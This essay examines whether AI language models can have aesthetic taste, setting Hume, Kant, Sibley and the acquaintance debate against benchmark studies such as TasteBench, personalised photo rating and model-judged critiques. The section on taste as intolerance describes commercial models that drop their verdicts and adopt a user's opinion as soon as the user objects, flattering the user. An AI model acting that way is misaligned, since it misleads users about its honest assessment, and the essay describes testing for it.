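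For Hume, delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient, even in tiny amounts and mixed with others. He illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume added that the relatives' palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but the people laughing would have been harder to convince.

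Hume compares the general rules of criticism, which are drawn from admired works, to the key on a leather thong found in a wine barrel, which proved right two tasters who had been mocked for detecting iron and leather. To convince a bad critic, Hume would state a principle and show it at work in books where the critic already feels its effect. He would then show that it also applies to the passage where the critic felt nothing, and the critic would have to conclude that he had missed something.

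Practice means long experience of one kind of art, and rereading the work being judged. Hume warned that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon stops pleasing, which may be the problem with opening B and its October light. Comparison matters because someone who has only seen crude paintings will admire their bright colours. To be free of prejudice, a critic must set aside any friendship or rivalry with the author and take the point of view of the audience the work was made for. Good sense keeps prejudice in check and lets the critic see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose.

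### How close a language model comes

Some people argue that a language model fits Hume's description of a good critic better than any human. Its training text contains more fiction and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime, which meets his requirements of practice and comparison, and it has no friends or rivals among authors to prejudice it. It may not feel anything, but on this view feeling mattered to Hume only as a way to reach a verdict that good critics share. The model has learned from evidence of those verdicts, such as which poems people quote and which novels they still praise.

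*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes preference training as "industrializing" Hume's standard by pooling the choices of many true judges. This assumes that the raters are experts in their field. But OpenAI did not choose the labellers it hired in 2022 for being good critics, and Hume thought true judges were rare even in the most polished ages. Wu and colleagues add that training data and reward models often track clicks and shares, which outrage can produce without any craft. Hume relied on time to correct such errors, citing Homer, who pleased Athens and still pleased London two thousand years later. The text a model is first trained on reflects that slow correction for old books, but nothing comparable exists for new ones.

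Good sense is probably the easiest of Hume's five marks for a model to meet, at least in part. It resembles the coherence and fit to the brief in Wu and colleagues' rubric, and a model can explain how a scene serves a plot. Practice is less straightforward, because a model that praises a famous sonnet may be drawing on the sonnet or on three centuries of commentary about it. A model that has to answer in one word is rather like a critic judging a work after the hurried first reading that Hume distrusted.

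Delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients, is harder still for a model. The small ingredients of a story are its words, and the model has all of them. But a text-only model cannot hear, so it must work out rhythm and rhyme from spelling and from what people have written about pronunciation. It has no access at all to the taste of wine.

The key in Hume's story proves that there was iron in the cask, but not that the wine was otherwise good or that a hint of iron makes wine worse. A laboratory instrument might detect iron that no palate could, but that wouldn't make it a good judge of wine. Hume's critic has "delicate sentiment", so she both notices small details and is pleased or displeased by them. A model might detect the same details without being pleased or displeased.

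An experimenter can at least test whether a model notices flaws by adding them on purpose. She could take a good story, alter one sentence so that the grieving daughter briefly sounds like an estate agent, and ask the model which version is better without saying what changed. She would also need to test harmless edits for comparison. If the model prefers the original when an edit adds a flaw that skilled editors recognise, and shows no consistent preference when the edit is harmless, it can detect flaws, which is one part of what Hume called delicacy of taste.

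A model bears no personal grudges, but it learns from the writing of prejudiced people. Hume, in the same essay that recommends an open mind, dismisses the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance" and assumes that a "peasant or Indian" would admire the coarsest daubing. The essay is almost certainly in the training text of every large model, along with much criticism by people who shared his assumptions. Some literatures have also attracted far more commentary than others. Hume's remedy for prejudice was to imagine oneself in the position of the intended audience. A model can write from nearly any audience's position when asked, but it may not do so unprompted. The swaps that expose surface cues would also help expose prejudice, for example by changing the author's country.

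A model's verdict may also not be independent of other people's. The joint verdict of Hume's critics carries weight because each of them responded to the work herself. If three out of four critics admire a new novel and a fifth person, who hasn't read it, reports the majority view as his own, the count goes from 3–1 to 4–1, but nobody has learned anything more about the novel. A model that echoes the consensus likewise adds a vote without adding any information about the work.

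Hume admitted that it was embarrassing to be asked where to find true critics and how to tell them from pretenders. He answered that these are questions of fact, which people can investigate like any others. Researchers can likewise test whether a model makes fine distinctions or shows prejudice without first deciding whether it has taste.

### Kant on borrowed verdicts and rules

Kant agreed with Hume that a judgement of beauty rests on a feeling, but he was stricter in requiring that the feeling be the judging person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) quotes his case of a man who does not find a poem beautiful. A "hundred voices" praising it won't make him agree inwardly, and he can see that their agreement doesn't prove the poem beautiful.

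Kant thought rules were no better as proof. If there were principles of taste, someone who had never read opening A could reason like this:

1. Every story that opens in the middle of a quarrel opens well.
2. Opening A starts in the middle of a quarrel.
3. So opening A is good.

The reasoning is valid, but Kant denied that any premise like the first is true. Francis Hutcheson had earlier proposed that beautiful things combine uniformity and variety in the right proportion. As the encyclopedia points out, it isn't clear that a person without taste could tell when the proportion was right.

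Kant also distinguished the beautiful from the agreeable. Someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone to agree, whereas people who disagree about whether Canary wine is pleasant don't think each other mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on aesthetic judgement explains that food experts know what will please a certain kind of palate. On this view the majority can be wrong about what is beautiful, though not about what tastes nice to normal people.

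A reward model closely resembles the food expert. Even a perfect one would predict only what its raters find agreeable, and if they changed their minds, the correct predictions would change too.

According to Kant, the pleasure in beauty is also "disinterested", meaning that it neither comes from a desire for the thing nor creates one. Lacking desire isn't enough to meet this condition, since even a thermometer has no desires. A model presumably doesn't desire the things it judges, but it would also have to take pleasure in them.

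Kant explained this pleasure as a "free play" between imagination and understanding, two faculties he believed all humans share. Dwivedi (2025) takes his account to bear directly on whether a machine can "know beauty". If he was right, a machine would need something like these faculties, and their harmony would have to please it. But the encyclopedia calls this part of Kant's theory highly controversial and not particularly plausible. His description of how people judge beauty doesn't depend on it, so a machine's lack of free play might not show that it can't judge beauty.

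### Sibley on grace

The British philosopher Frank Sibley developed the point about rules in papers of 1959 and 1965, arguing that no list of plain features guarantees an aesthetic quality such as grace. A vase's grace may depend on its slender neck, thin walls and pale glaze, so that a potter who thickened the neck would spoil it. But another vase with a slender neck and a pale glaze might look feeble. Sibley held that telling the two apart takes aesthetic perception, which a person can lack even if they can measure both vases and identify their colours.

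This limits what a rubric can do. Wu and colleagues ask their judges to consider craft and coherence, but a judge already needs some taste to apply those criteria, because they aren't plain features like height or word count. Two editors can accept the same rubric and still disagree about A and B.

Sibley denied that there is a law connecting plain features with grace. This leaves room for a physical process that recognises grace case by case. Brains seem to contain such a process, because people can see that a vase is graceful although their eyes receive only light. A neural network also receives only plain features, such as the brightness of each pixel, so Sibley's claim does not rule out neural networks on that ground.

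If a network reliably picked out graceful vases, a follower of Sibley could say that it had a kind of aesthetic perception, or that it was tracking something that merely tends to go with grace. Testing it on unfamiliar styles would help to decide between these explanations. A network that had only learned what graceful Greek vases have in common should do badly on Danish ones. The follower could also insist that perception must involve conscious experience, but then the network's success with vases would no longer be relevant evidence. Some philosophers read Sibley's remark that aesthetic judgement needs aesthetic perception as a substantive thesis, and others as a stipulation about how he would use the words. If it was a stipulation, it can show only that his term "aesthetic judgement" doesn't apply to a machine.

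### The acquaintance principle

In 1980 Richard Wollheim gave the best-known statement of the rule against adopting other people's aesthetic judgements. His acquaintance principle is that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He added that one person can't pass them to another, "except within very narrow limits".

Taken literally, the principle is too strict, because people learn a good deal about a painting from a photograph. Its defenders therefore accept surrogates, meaning copies or pictures that show enough of the original's relevant features.

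Conceptual art poses a harder problem. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is an ordinary urinal presented as a sculpture, and someone who knows this may feel that seeing it would add little. Louise Hanson argued in 2015 that people can judge the artistic value of such works from a description alone, and that the principle, at least as many critics understand it, is therefore false.

*In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli, 2023) replies that many of these verdicts aren't aesthetic. Anyone can learn from a book that *Fountain* is a seminal work in the history of art, just as they can with the *Mona Lisa*. The principle covers judgements such as whether a work is elegant, and such judgements may not suit some conceptual works.

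His other reply is that some conceptual works may be ideas, at least in part, so reading a good paraphrase would be a way of becoming acquainted with the work. A paraphrase like that can present an idea, much as an English translation of *Death in Venice* presents a lot of what is in Thomas Mann's German. Hanson objects that the work seems to last exactly as long as the object does. But the original urinal has disappeared, and Duchamp accepted replacements, apparently without creating a new work each time.

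Sauchelli also separates two versions of the principle. One requires experience of the object or a surrogate for it, and the other requires experience of the aesthetic property, such as a particular kind of balance. Seeing Titian's *Diana and Actaeon*, for example, gives a viewer a fair idea of how he balances the figures in *Diana and Callisto*. Both versions require the experience to be in the right format. Tapping on a painting while blindfolded, for instance, doesn't help a visitor judge its colours.

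This is a reasonable defence, but if translations and paraphrases count as surrogates, the principle excludes much less than Wollheim's wording suggests.

### Models that read, models that see, and people who read reviews

A text-only model judging a short story receives it in the right format. Sauchelli notes that most philosophers in this debate don't equate acquaintance with sense perception, because people can be acquainted with novels and even theorems. So a lack of eyes doesn't by itself disqualify a model from judging opening A.

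A painting is different, because a text-only model can only have a description of it. *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery* calls what a person gets from such a description "second-hand experience". She pictures the painting and judges what she pictures, which is more than accepting someone else's judgement but less than seeing the painting. A text-only model is in this position at best. The colour-naming experiment described earlier suggests that such a model can represent how colours relate to each other, so it might correctly say that two of them clash, but the experiment doesn't show that the model pictures them.

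A model that takes in images can receive a photograph of the painting, which would be an acceptable surrogate for a human, so it no longer has to rely on a description. The same goes for a recording of a song. Whether the model meets the principle depends on what "first-hand experience" means. Sauchelli uses the phrase for experience that isn't inferred or taken from testimony, and a model processing the photograph seems to meet the part about testimony. But if experience must also be conscious, giving the model a photograph does no more to meet the principle than giving it a description.

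Even with fiction, having the words may not be enough to be acquainted with the work. A reader of opening A imagines the woman on the phone and perhaps hears her voice tighten over the price of moving the piano. Tooming argues in *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance* that imagination is sometimes the basic way to become acquainted with a work and sometimes only a substitute, depending on the standards for that kind of art. If imagination is the basic way for short stories, a model could process every word of A without being acquainted with it.

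*Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* (2024) argues that some aesthetic concepts are so fine-grained that people can't acquire them from certain forms of testimony. A person who has only read about "smoky" singing voices may use the word correctly but fail to pick the smoky voice out of three recordings. Testers could give the same task to a model that accepts audio, using new recordings without captions.

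People often judge without acquaintance too. A woman who has read ten reviews of a film but hasn't seen it may say that it's beautifully shot. Philosophers who think she can't legitimately form that judgement are called pessimists about aesthetic testimony, and their opponents optimists. Some pessimists think the reviews can't give her knowledge. Others accept that they can, but think she shouldn't rely on them. C. Thi Nguyen, for instance, holds that the point of engaging with art is the activity of judging, and compares deferring to a critic with taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. Malcolm Budd, an optimist, points out that a person can understand that something is green without having seen its particular shade, and he doesn't see why beauty should be different.

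A model that assesses a film from its reviews is in much the same position as this woman. If she can learn from reliable reviews that the film is beautifully shot, a model's report based on those reviews could be just as accurate and well supported. Neither she nor the model has exercised taste. Alcaraz León (2023) takes the debate to suggest that exercising aesthetic judgement involves more than endorsing verdicts that happen to be correct. The taxi comparison applies very well to a person who leaves a cinema and asks a chatbot what to think. It applies less well to models, since nobody has shown that a model misses anything by skipping the race.

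Someone who checks a critic's reliability by comparing their opinions of films they have both seen can learn that they share a standard, but not that the standard is good. An editor who trusts a model because it agreed with her about the last fifty stories has likewise learned only that its judgements match her standard. The same limit applies to every measurement of agreement between models and human raters.

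### Whether taste requires felt pleasure

Hume and Kant both put a feeling at the centre of taste, and critics of machine taste often turn this into an argument:

1. A judgement of taste rests on pleasure or displeasure that the judge feels.
2. Two systems could give the same verdicts even though only one of them feels anything.
3. So good verdicts can't show that a system makes judgements of taste.

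The first premise is too strong if it covers every verdict. An editor with a heavy cold may feel nothing as she reads opening A and still rightly pass it on because it resembles openings that have moved her before. The encyclopedia's entry on aesthetic judgement allows such indirect cases, since it connects felt responses with a person's judgements as a whole rather than with each one.

But on that looser view, a model's verdicts are also connected with felt responses, those of the people who wrote the reviews and chose between the answers. The model's verdicts would be derivative but not meaningless, like those of the intern who copies his editor. To exclude the model, a critic has to add that the responses must at some point have been the judge's own.

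A decent reason to require that a judge have responses of her own is that they let her correct a tradition as well as pass it on. She may be bored by a supposed masterpiece, say so, and find over the years that other readers come to agree. A system that only extrapolates from other people's pleasure has no separate evidence about whether the masterpiece is boring. A tester could check whether a model reaches unpopular verdicts that good critics later adopt. Success would show that the model does more than repeat the consensus, but not that it felt anything, because it might have inferred its verdicts from other works.

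If taste requires felt pleasure, the dispute is about whether models feel, and more correct verdicts on stories won't settle it. A model's statement that a poem moved it is also weak evidence, because its training text contains many such statements by people. Researchers could look inside the model for a state that does what pleasure does in a reader, such as keeping attention on a passage and influencing the verdict before any reasons appear. Finding one would satisfy functionalists, who define pleasure by what it does. Others would still ask whether the state felt like anything, and there is no agreed test for that.

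Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, give a reason to be careful with arguments of this kind. They observe, in discussing works that AI produces, that people tend to define what is human as the opposite of the algorithmic. They warn that examining a machine's work is pointless if we assume from the start that it lacks what we're looking for. The requirement of felt pleasure is about two centuries older than computers, so it wasn't invented to exclude machines. But it would become an excuse for excluding them if a critic waived it for an editor with a cold and insisted on it for every verdict by a model.

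### Taste as intolerance

Another argument against machine taste is based on how models are sold. On this view, people with taste are distinguished mostly by what they can't stand. Tolstoy, for example, found Shakespeare repellent and tedious, and Nabokov was scathing about Dostoevsky. A commercial model has to please millions of customers who like different things, so it will praise spring to one user and autumn to another, and if someone objects to its opinion, it apologises and adopts theirs. According to this argument, a preference that changes with the audience isn't a real preference, and companies won't fix this because a model with firm standards would offend paying customers.

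Rejecting things is easy, however. If a magazine receives 4,000 stories a year and publishes 20, a program with no taste can agree with the editor 99.5% of the time by rejecting everything. A better test of its taste is which 20 it would keep. Hume also thought critics were wrong to approve of only one style and condemn all the others, so Tolstoy's loathing of Shakespeare may have been a gap in his taste.

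The argument is better if it's about constancy. Hume accepted that some differences in taste are blameless, and remarked that a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. There is no right answer about which to prefer, but each reader has a favourite, and Hume thought people choose favourite authors much as they choose friends. A model has no age, and often takes on whatever temperament the conversation suggests. On this argument, a single person can change the model's judgement, while Kant's man keeps his even when a hundred people disagree with him. The model could explain the appeal of all three authors without favouring any of them.

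An experimenter can test whether a model's verdicts are constant by asking it to judge the same work for users with different stated tastes, or by objecting to a verdict and seeing whether the model keeps it. She should compare the effect of bare insistence ("I disagree, look again") with that of good reasons, because a critic who never changes her mind is no better than one who always does. Hume's bad critic is supposed to give way once someone shows him what he missed.

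The commercial premise is much less secure. It describes which products companies find profitable, and that could change. A magazine that wanted a harsh first reader might well pay for one, and a developer could train a model to be harsh. Some people who make this argument accept that machines could have taste in principle. In that case, their argument explains why a particular chatbot flatters its users, but it doesn't show that machines cannot have taste.

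### Taste as something people share

Celine Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, disputes the technology industry's belief that taste will be left to humans once AI does the rest. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has called taste "a new core skill". Nguyen thinks people in the industry treat taste as a competitive asset that some have more of than others, and rarely explain what it is. She also reports the literary scholar Leif Weatherby's view that taste can't be the last thing reserved for humans, because models already incorporate judgements of taste, from works of criticism to numerical ratings of their answers. *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* makes a related complaint in Kant's terms. It argues that a manager who invokes taste still tells others what they ought to do but no longer claims that everyone should agree, which leaves only a private decision backed by the manager's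 rank.

Nguyen trained herself as a designer by scrolling through thousands of posters and magazine pages, then improved through feedback from teachers and colleagues. She admits that this sounds a lot like how developers train a model, but she thinks the difference lies in selectivity. She estimates from a legal settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors that the company's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. She still prefers the short stories of Lydia Davis, who has almost certainly read fewer, to any that Claude Opus 4.8 has written.

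Her example is about writing stories, though, and someone can judge fiction very well without being able to write it. The example also doesn't isolate the effect of selectivity, because Davis differs from Claude in many other ways. Researchers could test the idea more directly by training one model on a small, carefully chosen library and a similar model on a huge, indiscriminate one, then comparing their judgements of new work.

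Nguyen also values reading and looking that seem like a waste of time. She pored over Belgian fashion from the 1990s when screenshots of business software would have been more useful for her job, and the mathematician June Huh left school to become a poet. Models also take in plenty of useless material, but Nguyen followed her own interest from one thing to the next, and often someone she loved had started her on it. She still orders cardamom pastries because of a former girlfriend. A model's developers choose most of what it learns from. An agent with lasting memory could choose some of its own reading, though, and researchers could see whether it developed different preferences from its copies.

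Nguyen doesn't conclude that taste is just a matter of influence. She finds the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who explained tastes by social class, too cynical, and has a similar objection to René Girard's theory that people desire what others desire. Other people want too many different things for anyone to copy them all, so each person still has to choose. Nguyen prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which people who judge something beautiful compare their own reaction with the reactions they imagine others having. They can't prove they are right, but they can try to persuade others. Nguyen thinks people refine their tastes by explaining them to each other, and that disagreement is part of the pleasure.

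Researchers could test some of this by having a model defend its choice of opening A to several editors who prefer B, then checking whether the exchange improves the model's or the editors' verdicts on other stories. Nguyen's larger claim, that people come to understand themselves and each other through their tastes, is about people and could be true regardless of how well machines judge.

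## Comparisons with human verdicts on art, writing and design

Researchers can measure how often a model's verdicts match those of people known for their taste, even if philosophers never settle whether a machine could have taste. They have done this for photographs, posters and book covers, and have also compared models' own critiques, designs and fiction with human work. The results are easy to misread because experts also disagree with each other.

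### What agreement with experts can show

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which a model picks the same item as a human judge. Guessing scores 50%. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is usually below 100% because no single set of answers can match several judges who disagree.

Suppose several editors compare many pairs of story openings, and each pair has an underlying verdict, meaning the choice that most editors of this kind would make. Each editor gives that verdict 80% of the time, and her lapses are independent of everyone else's. Two editors agree when both give the underlying verdict or both miss it:

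0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

The editors agree with each other on 68% of pairs. A program that always gave the underlying verdict would agree with each editor more often than that, on 80% of pairs, which is the noise ceiling here.

An imperfect program could also agree with the editors more often than they agree with each other. If it gives the underlying verdict with probability p, it agrees with any one editor on 0.2 + 0.6p of the pairs, which is more than 68% whenever p is above 0.8. Suppose these editors tend to like brisk openings, so that the underlying verdict is for the shorter one in 90% of pairs. A program with no taste, which only counts words and picks the shorter opening, would then agree with each editor on 74% of pairs, compared with 68% between two editors.

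Testers often compare a model's verdicts with a panel's majority vote instead of with individual verdicts. If three editors each independently give the underlying verdict on 80% of pairs, their majority gives it on 89.6%. Each of the three agrees with the majority on 84% of pairs, partly because her own vote counts towards it, while an equally good editor from outside the panel would agree on only 74%. The model has no vote on the panel either, so the fair comparison is with the outside editor's 74%.

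The example treats disagreement as random lapses, but it could also come from settled differences in taste. Suppose one editor in five loves lush prose and goes against the rest on every pair. Two editors picked at random from a large pool would still agree on 68% of pairs on average, and the majority's verdict would match 80% of individual choices. But a program given a list of the editors who love lush prose could match every choice. A tester can distinguish the two cases by having the same editor judge the same pairs twice. She'll agree with her earlier choices on every pair if her taste is settled, but on only 68% if her lapses are random.

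### TasteBench

Wu and colleagues, whose pilot data had the lopsided ordering and revealing file names, built TasteBench, a benchmark of 250 pairs. Eighty pairs show posters, photographs or screen designs, 60 show logos or packaging, 60 concern book covers or passages of prose, and 50 concern technical work such as code snippets. Three experts chose the better item in each pair without seeing likes or view counts, and the majority choice became the right answer.

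Wu and colleagues shuffled the order when they tested models, so that the better item came first in about 47% of pairs. Five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2%. All five got every book, branding and technology pair right and differed only on the visual pairs, where they got between 67 and 73 out of 80.

The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs. Experts don't agree that often about close calls, so the models must have earned these high scores on easy pairs. Three editors like those in the example above would all agree on only about 52% of pairs, or 130 out of 250. On the same assumptions, TasteBench's experts would each have to give the underlying verdict about 99.6% of the time to be unanimous as often as they were. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a category as unmeasured if every model gets full marks in it.

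The ranking of the models supports the same conclusion. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that replaced one that had stalled, came second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The gaps are within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues also scored the models on a harder subset of 107 pairs, where visual accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 82.5%. But they had chosen the visual pairs partly because these same models got them wrong, so the low scores are weak evidence of how a model would do on new pairs.

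TasteBench can also present the same pair with no context, with a fitting context such as a period style, and with a deliberately misleading one. A poster that suits the loud graphics of 2000 may not suit a minimal product of the 2020s, and someone with taste should see that the brief changes the answer. A model that had only learned which items people admire would give the same verdict each time. Wu and colleagues prepared ten such sets, but no expert has labelled them and no model has answered them yet.

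### Predicting one person's taste

If tastes in photographs really differ, a system might do better by learning one person's taste than the average. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested this with 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The system learned from 255 of each person's ratings and predicted the other 45.

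An image network, trained first on average ratings from a large collection and then on the person's own ratings, makes a rough prediction of how the person will rate a photograph. A language model asks the person 35 questions, such as what subjects they like and whether a picture has ever given them goosebumps. It then looks at photographs whose ratings a provisional formula predicted badly, and proposes descriptions that might explain the errors, such as "an empty street after rain" (an invented example). Another language model scores how well each description fits each photograph. A final statistical model combines those scores with the image network's prediction.

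The full system missed the person's rating by 0.549 points on average, against 0.561 for the image network alone. This reduced the error by only 2.3%, but the average reduction was 21% on the 59 ratings of 5, given to the photographs people liked most. Without the interviews, the system was not reliably better than the image network, so the interviews seem to have helped.

Abe and colleagues also asked the participants to predict each other's ratings. Each studied the 255 ratings and the interview notes of five strangers, then guessed how those strangers had rated the remaining photographs. On average, the human predictors did worse than every automated one, and their mistakes were biased towards their own tastes. The full system beat the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 people, but so did the image network alone, which few would say has taste.

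More surprisingly, when people rated the same 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their original ones by more than the system's predictions had. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self can.

Random variation in ratings could explain why a system predicts a person's rating better than the person's own repeat rating does. Suppose each rating is a settled liking plus random variation that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A perfect predictor of the settled liking misses an actual rating by about 0.80σ on average. The person's second rating contains fresh variation, so it differs from the first by about √2 × 0.80σ, or 1.13σ. A predictor can therefore estimate the settled liking imperfectly and still beat a repeat rating. The experiment shows that ratings fluctuate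 and that a statistical system can filter out some of the fluctuation. This is useful, but it doesn't require the system to understand anyone's taste better than they do.

The comparison with other people also needs care, because the human predictors were strangers working from a set of ratings, a task that suits a statistical program well. Friends who had been to exhibitions together for years might do much better. The language models that saw only twelve of a person's ratings also varied a good deal, and newer ones weren't reliably better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the best human predictor for 17 of the 30 people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14.

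### Similar ratings, different feelings

Average ratings provide a real example of the noise ceiling. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 511 people each rated the beauty of 18 photographs, from a set of 347, on a nine-point scale. The researchers then put comparable questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were current models in mid-2025.

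On average, two people's ratings of the same photograph differed more than a person's rating differed from the models', even though the models rated photographs 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people did. The human average was closer to individual ratings than the models were. Apart from the offset, the models' ratings followed that average closely across the whole set. An average smooths out individual quirks, so a system that approximates it will be fairly close to most people without resembling anyone in particular.

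The participants had also clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt something, and had picked their three strongest emotions from a list of 32. In people, higher beauty ratings went with stronger sensations in the upper abdomen, and had no significant connection with sensations in any other part of the body. The models' beauty ratings mostly had no such connection with the abdomen, and higher ratings often went with weaker reported sensations in the hands and feet. The models matched people better on emotions. For both, joy and satisfaction went with higher beauty ratings and disgust with lower ones, though awe also went with beauty for the models and not for people.

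This is weaker evidence than it looks for Hume's and Kant's view that a person with taste feels something which a model does not. The models have no abdomen, and the numbers they gave may have little to do with how they reached their ratings. The method also differed, since people clicked on a picture whereas the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Abe and colleagues point out that developers may also have caused some of the mismatch. Anthropic, for instance, has published principles for training Claude that favour answers which don't imply having a body or feelings.

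Even in people, the study found only a correlation between the feeling in the abdomen and the verdict. The feeling may have produced the verdict, followed it, or had the same cause. The study does show that a system can come close to the average human rating while reporting quite different accompanying sensations. Inferring human-like experience from human-like ratings therefore requires a further argument.

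### Whether models agree with each other

Some tests of "machine taste" involve no human participants. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare songs and music videos by 14 South Korean girl groups. Six versions of audio models ranked 373 songs by sound alone, and 28 versions of video models ranked 278 videos with the sound off. Each model compared every pair of works by the same group in both orders, five times each. The researchers withheld song titles and popularity figures.

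They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs, depending on the group, and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random rankings produce a higher W when there are fewer judges. With m judges, the average rank correlation between two of them is

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

so the song figures correspond to average correlations between about −0.04 and 0.31, and the video figures to correlations between about 0.45 and 0.76. On this fairer scale the gap is even wider. For one group's songs, the audio models agreed no better than chance.

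Models from different developers agreed about the videos. Their agreement could equally come from recognising which videos are good or from a shared bias, perhaps towards expensive sets or fast editing. The 28 versions also don't provide 28 independent judgements, because many are larger and smaller versions of one model, or the same model with and without a reasoning mode.

A song's rank was also a poor guide to its video's rank. The two were clearly correlated for only one of the 14 groups, Twice. The models therefore weren't just recognising hits and ranking them highly in both formats, and the mismatch isn't a fault, since a good song can have a dull video. Wang and colleagues did find that the video rankings correlated with YouTube views to varying degrees. Views depend on fame and promotion as well as quality, so they can't show whether the models share good taste or just habits.

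### Written critiques

A critic should explain a verdict as well as give one. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for advice. Each photograph had three critiques by other members, and nine models then wrote their own.

For 100 photographs and six of the models, they showed a model judge one human critique and one model critique, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which would be more useful to the photographer. Four judges looked at the same 600 pairs. They agreed that critiques by the two strongest models, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, were usually better than the human ones. For two small models, the answer depended almost entirely on the judge:

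| Share of pairs in which the judge preferred the model's critique | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (small) | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| InternVL3-8B (small) | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |

GPT-4o preferred even a small model's photo critiques to those written by people, while Claude Opus 5 preferred the human critiques. These two judges agreed on 52.4% of the pairs, barely better than chance, whereas Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 85.8%. GPT-4o may favour critiques in its own style. When the researchers asked for model critiques of 30 to 60 words, close to the human average of 54, every judge's preference for the models' critiques fell by between 6 and 19 percentage points.

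The judges agreed much more when they rated how similar the two critiques in each pair were. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "mostly different", the four judges' averages for 150 of the pairs ranged from 1.81 to 2.57. Two people who rated the same pairs averaged 2.59. So the judges seem to have read the critiques in much the same way but valued them differently. Nobody asked the two people or the photographers which critiques were more useful, so even the unanimous verdict in favour of the strongest models came only from models.

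Other comparisons suggest what the judges may have been rewarding. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and mood in about 11%, while each of the nine models mentioned composition in more than 97% and mood in at least 61%. The keyword search behind these figures misses some mentions in short, informal human critiques, so the true gaps are probably smaller. But the models were less selective than people even when they wrote at human length. They also tended to repeat themselves when they wrote three critiques of one photograph, whereas three people usually noticed different things.

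Hume's critic notices small details, but a good critic also decides which of them to mention. A photographer who asks whether her horizon is crooked, for example, may not want comments on the lighting, colour and mood. A judge working from a checklist may see omissions as a weakness, though human critics often show judgement by leaving things out.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to the photographs. One of their measures turns each critique into a list of numbers that captures its general topic, then scores how closely two lists match. On this measure, GPT-5.5's critiques resembled the human critiques more than those resembled each other, with a score of 0.649 against 0.514. This is another form of the noise ceiling, because a critique that covers everything will overlap with almost anyone's. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.579 when the researchers withheld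 the photograph and left only its title and description, and 0.541 when they supplied the wrong photograph. The right photograph helped, especially for the strongest models, but much of the resemblance came from the photographer's text and from a general way of writing about photographs.

People can find AI-written art criticism convincing. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked participants to tell a GPT-4o system's critiques of artworks from critiques by experts, and the participants often had difficulty. The system followed a detailed framework taken from the philosopher Noël Carroll, who holds that a critic's main job is to evaluate a work and give reasons. It could also draw on summaries of 15 schools of criticism.

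The conditions made the model's task easier. To make the texts comparable, another GPT-4o system cut the experts' critiques to three paragraphs and removed anything a reader couldn't infer from the picture, such as the artist's name or historical background, which experts rely on heavily. The researchers also checked the generated critiques for factual errors before using them. Arita and colleagues discuss their result in terms of the "Generative AI Paradox", the idea that models can produce expert-level work without the understanding an expert would need to produce it. Testing whether people can identify the generated critiques can't show whether the model has that understanding, since a plausible critique can still be wrong about the painting.

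### Designs and award-winning work

Designers and novelists use taste whenever they keep one version of their work and throw away another. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in this role. They started from 403 award-winning designs, 100 of them posters from a competition covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the rest from the international ADC awards. For each design, they wrote a brief that gave the subject and purpose but left the appearance open. One brief asked for a poster that invited people to a mass swim in Vienna's Danube Canal and made clear that swimmers would need a ticket.

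Six image generators each produced one design per brief. A model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored every design and every award winner separately, without knowing which was which. These are its average scores for the posters:

| Source | Overall (out of 100) | Visual organisation (out of 10) | Originality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning posters | 78.3 | 7.01 | 7.72 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 8.29 | 7.14 |
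| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 8.12 | 6.36 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 7.76 | 6.54 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 8.02 | 6.29 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 8.21 | 6.15 |
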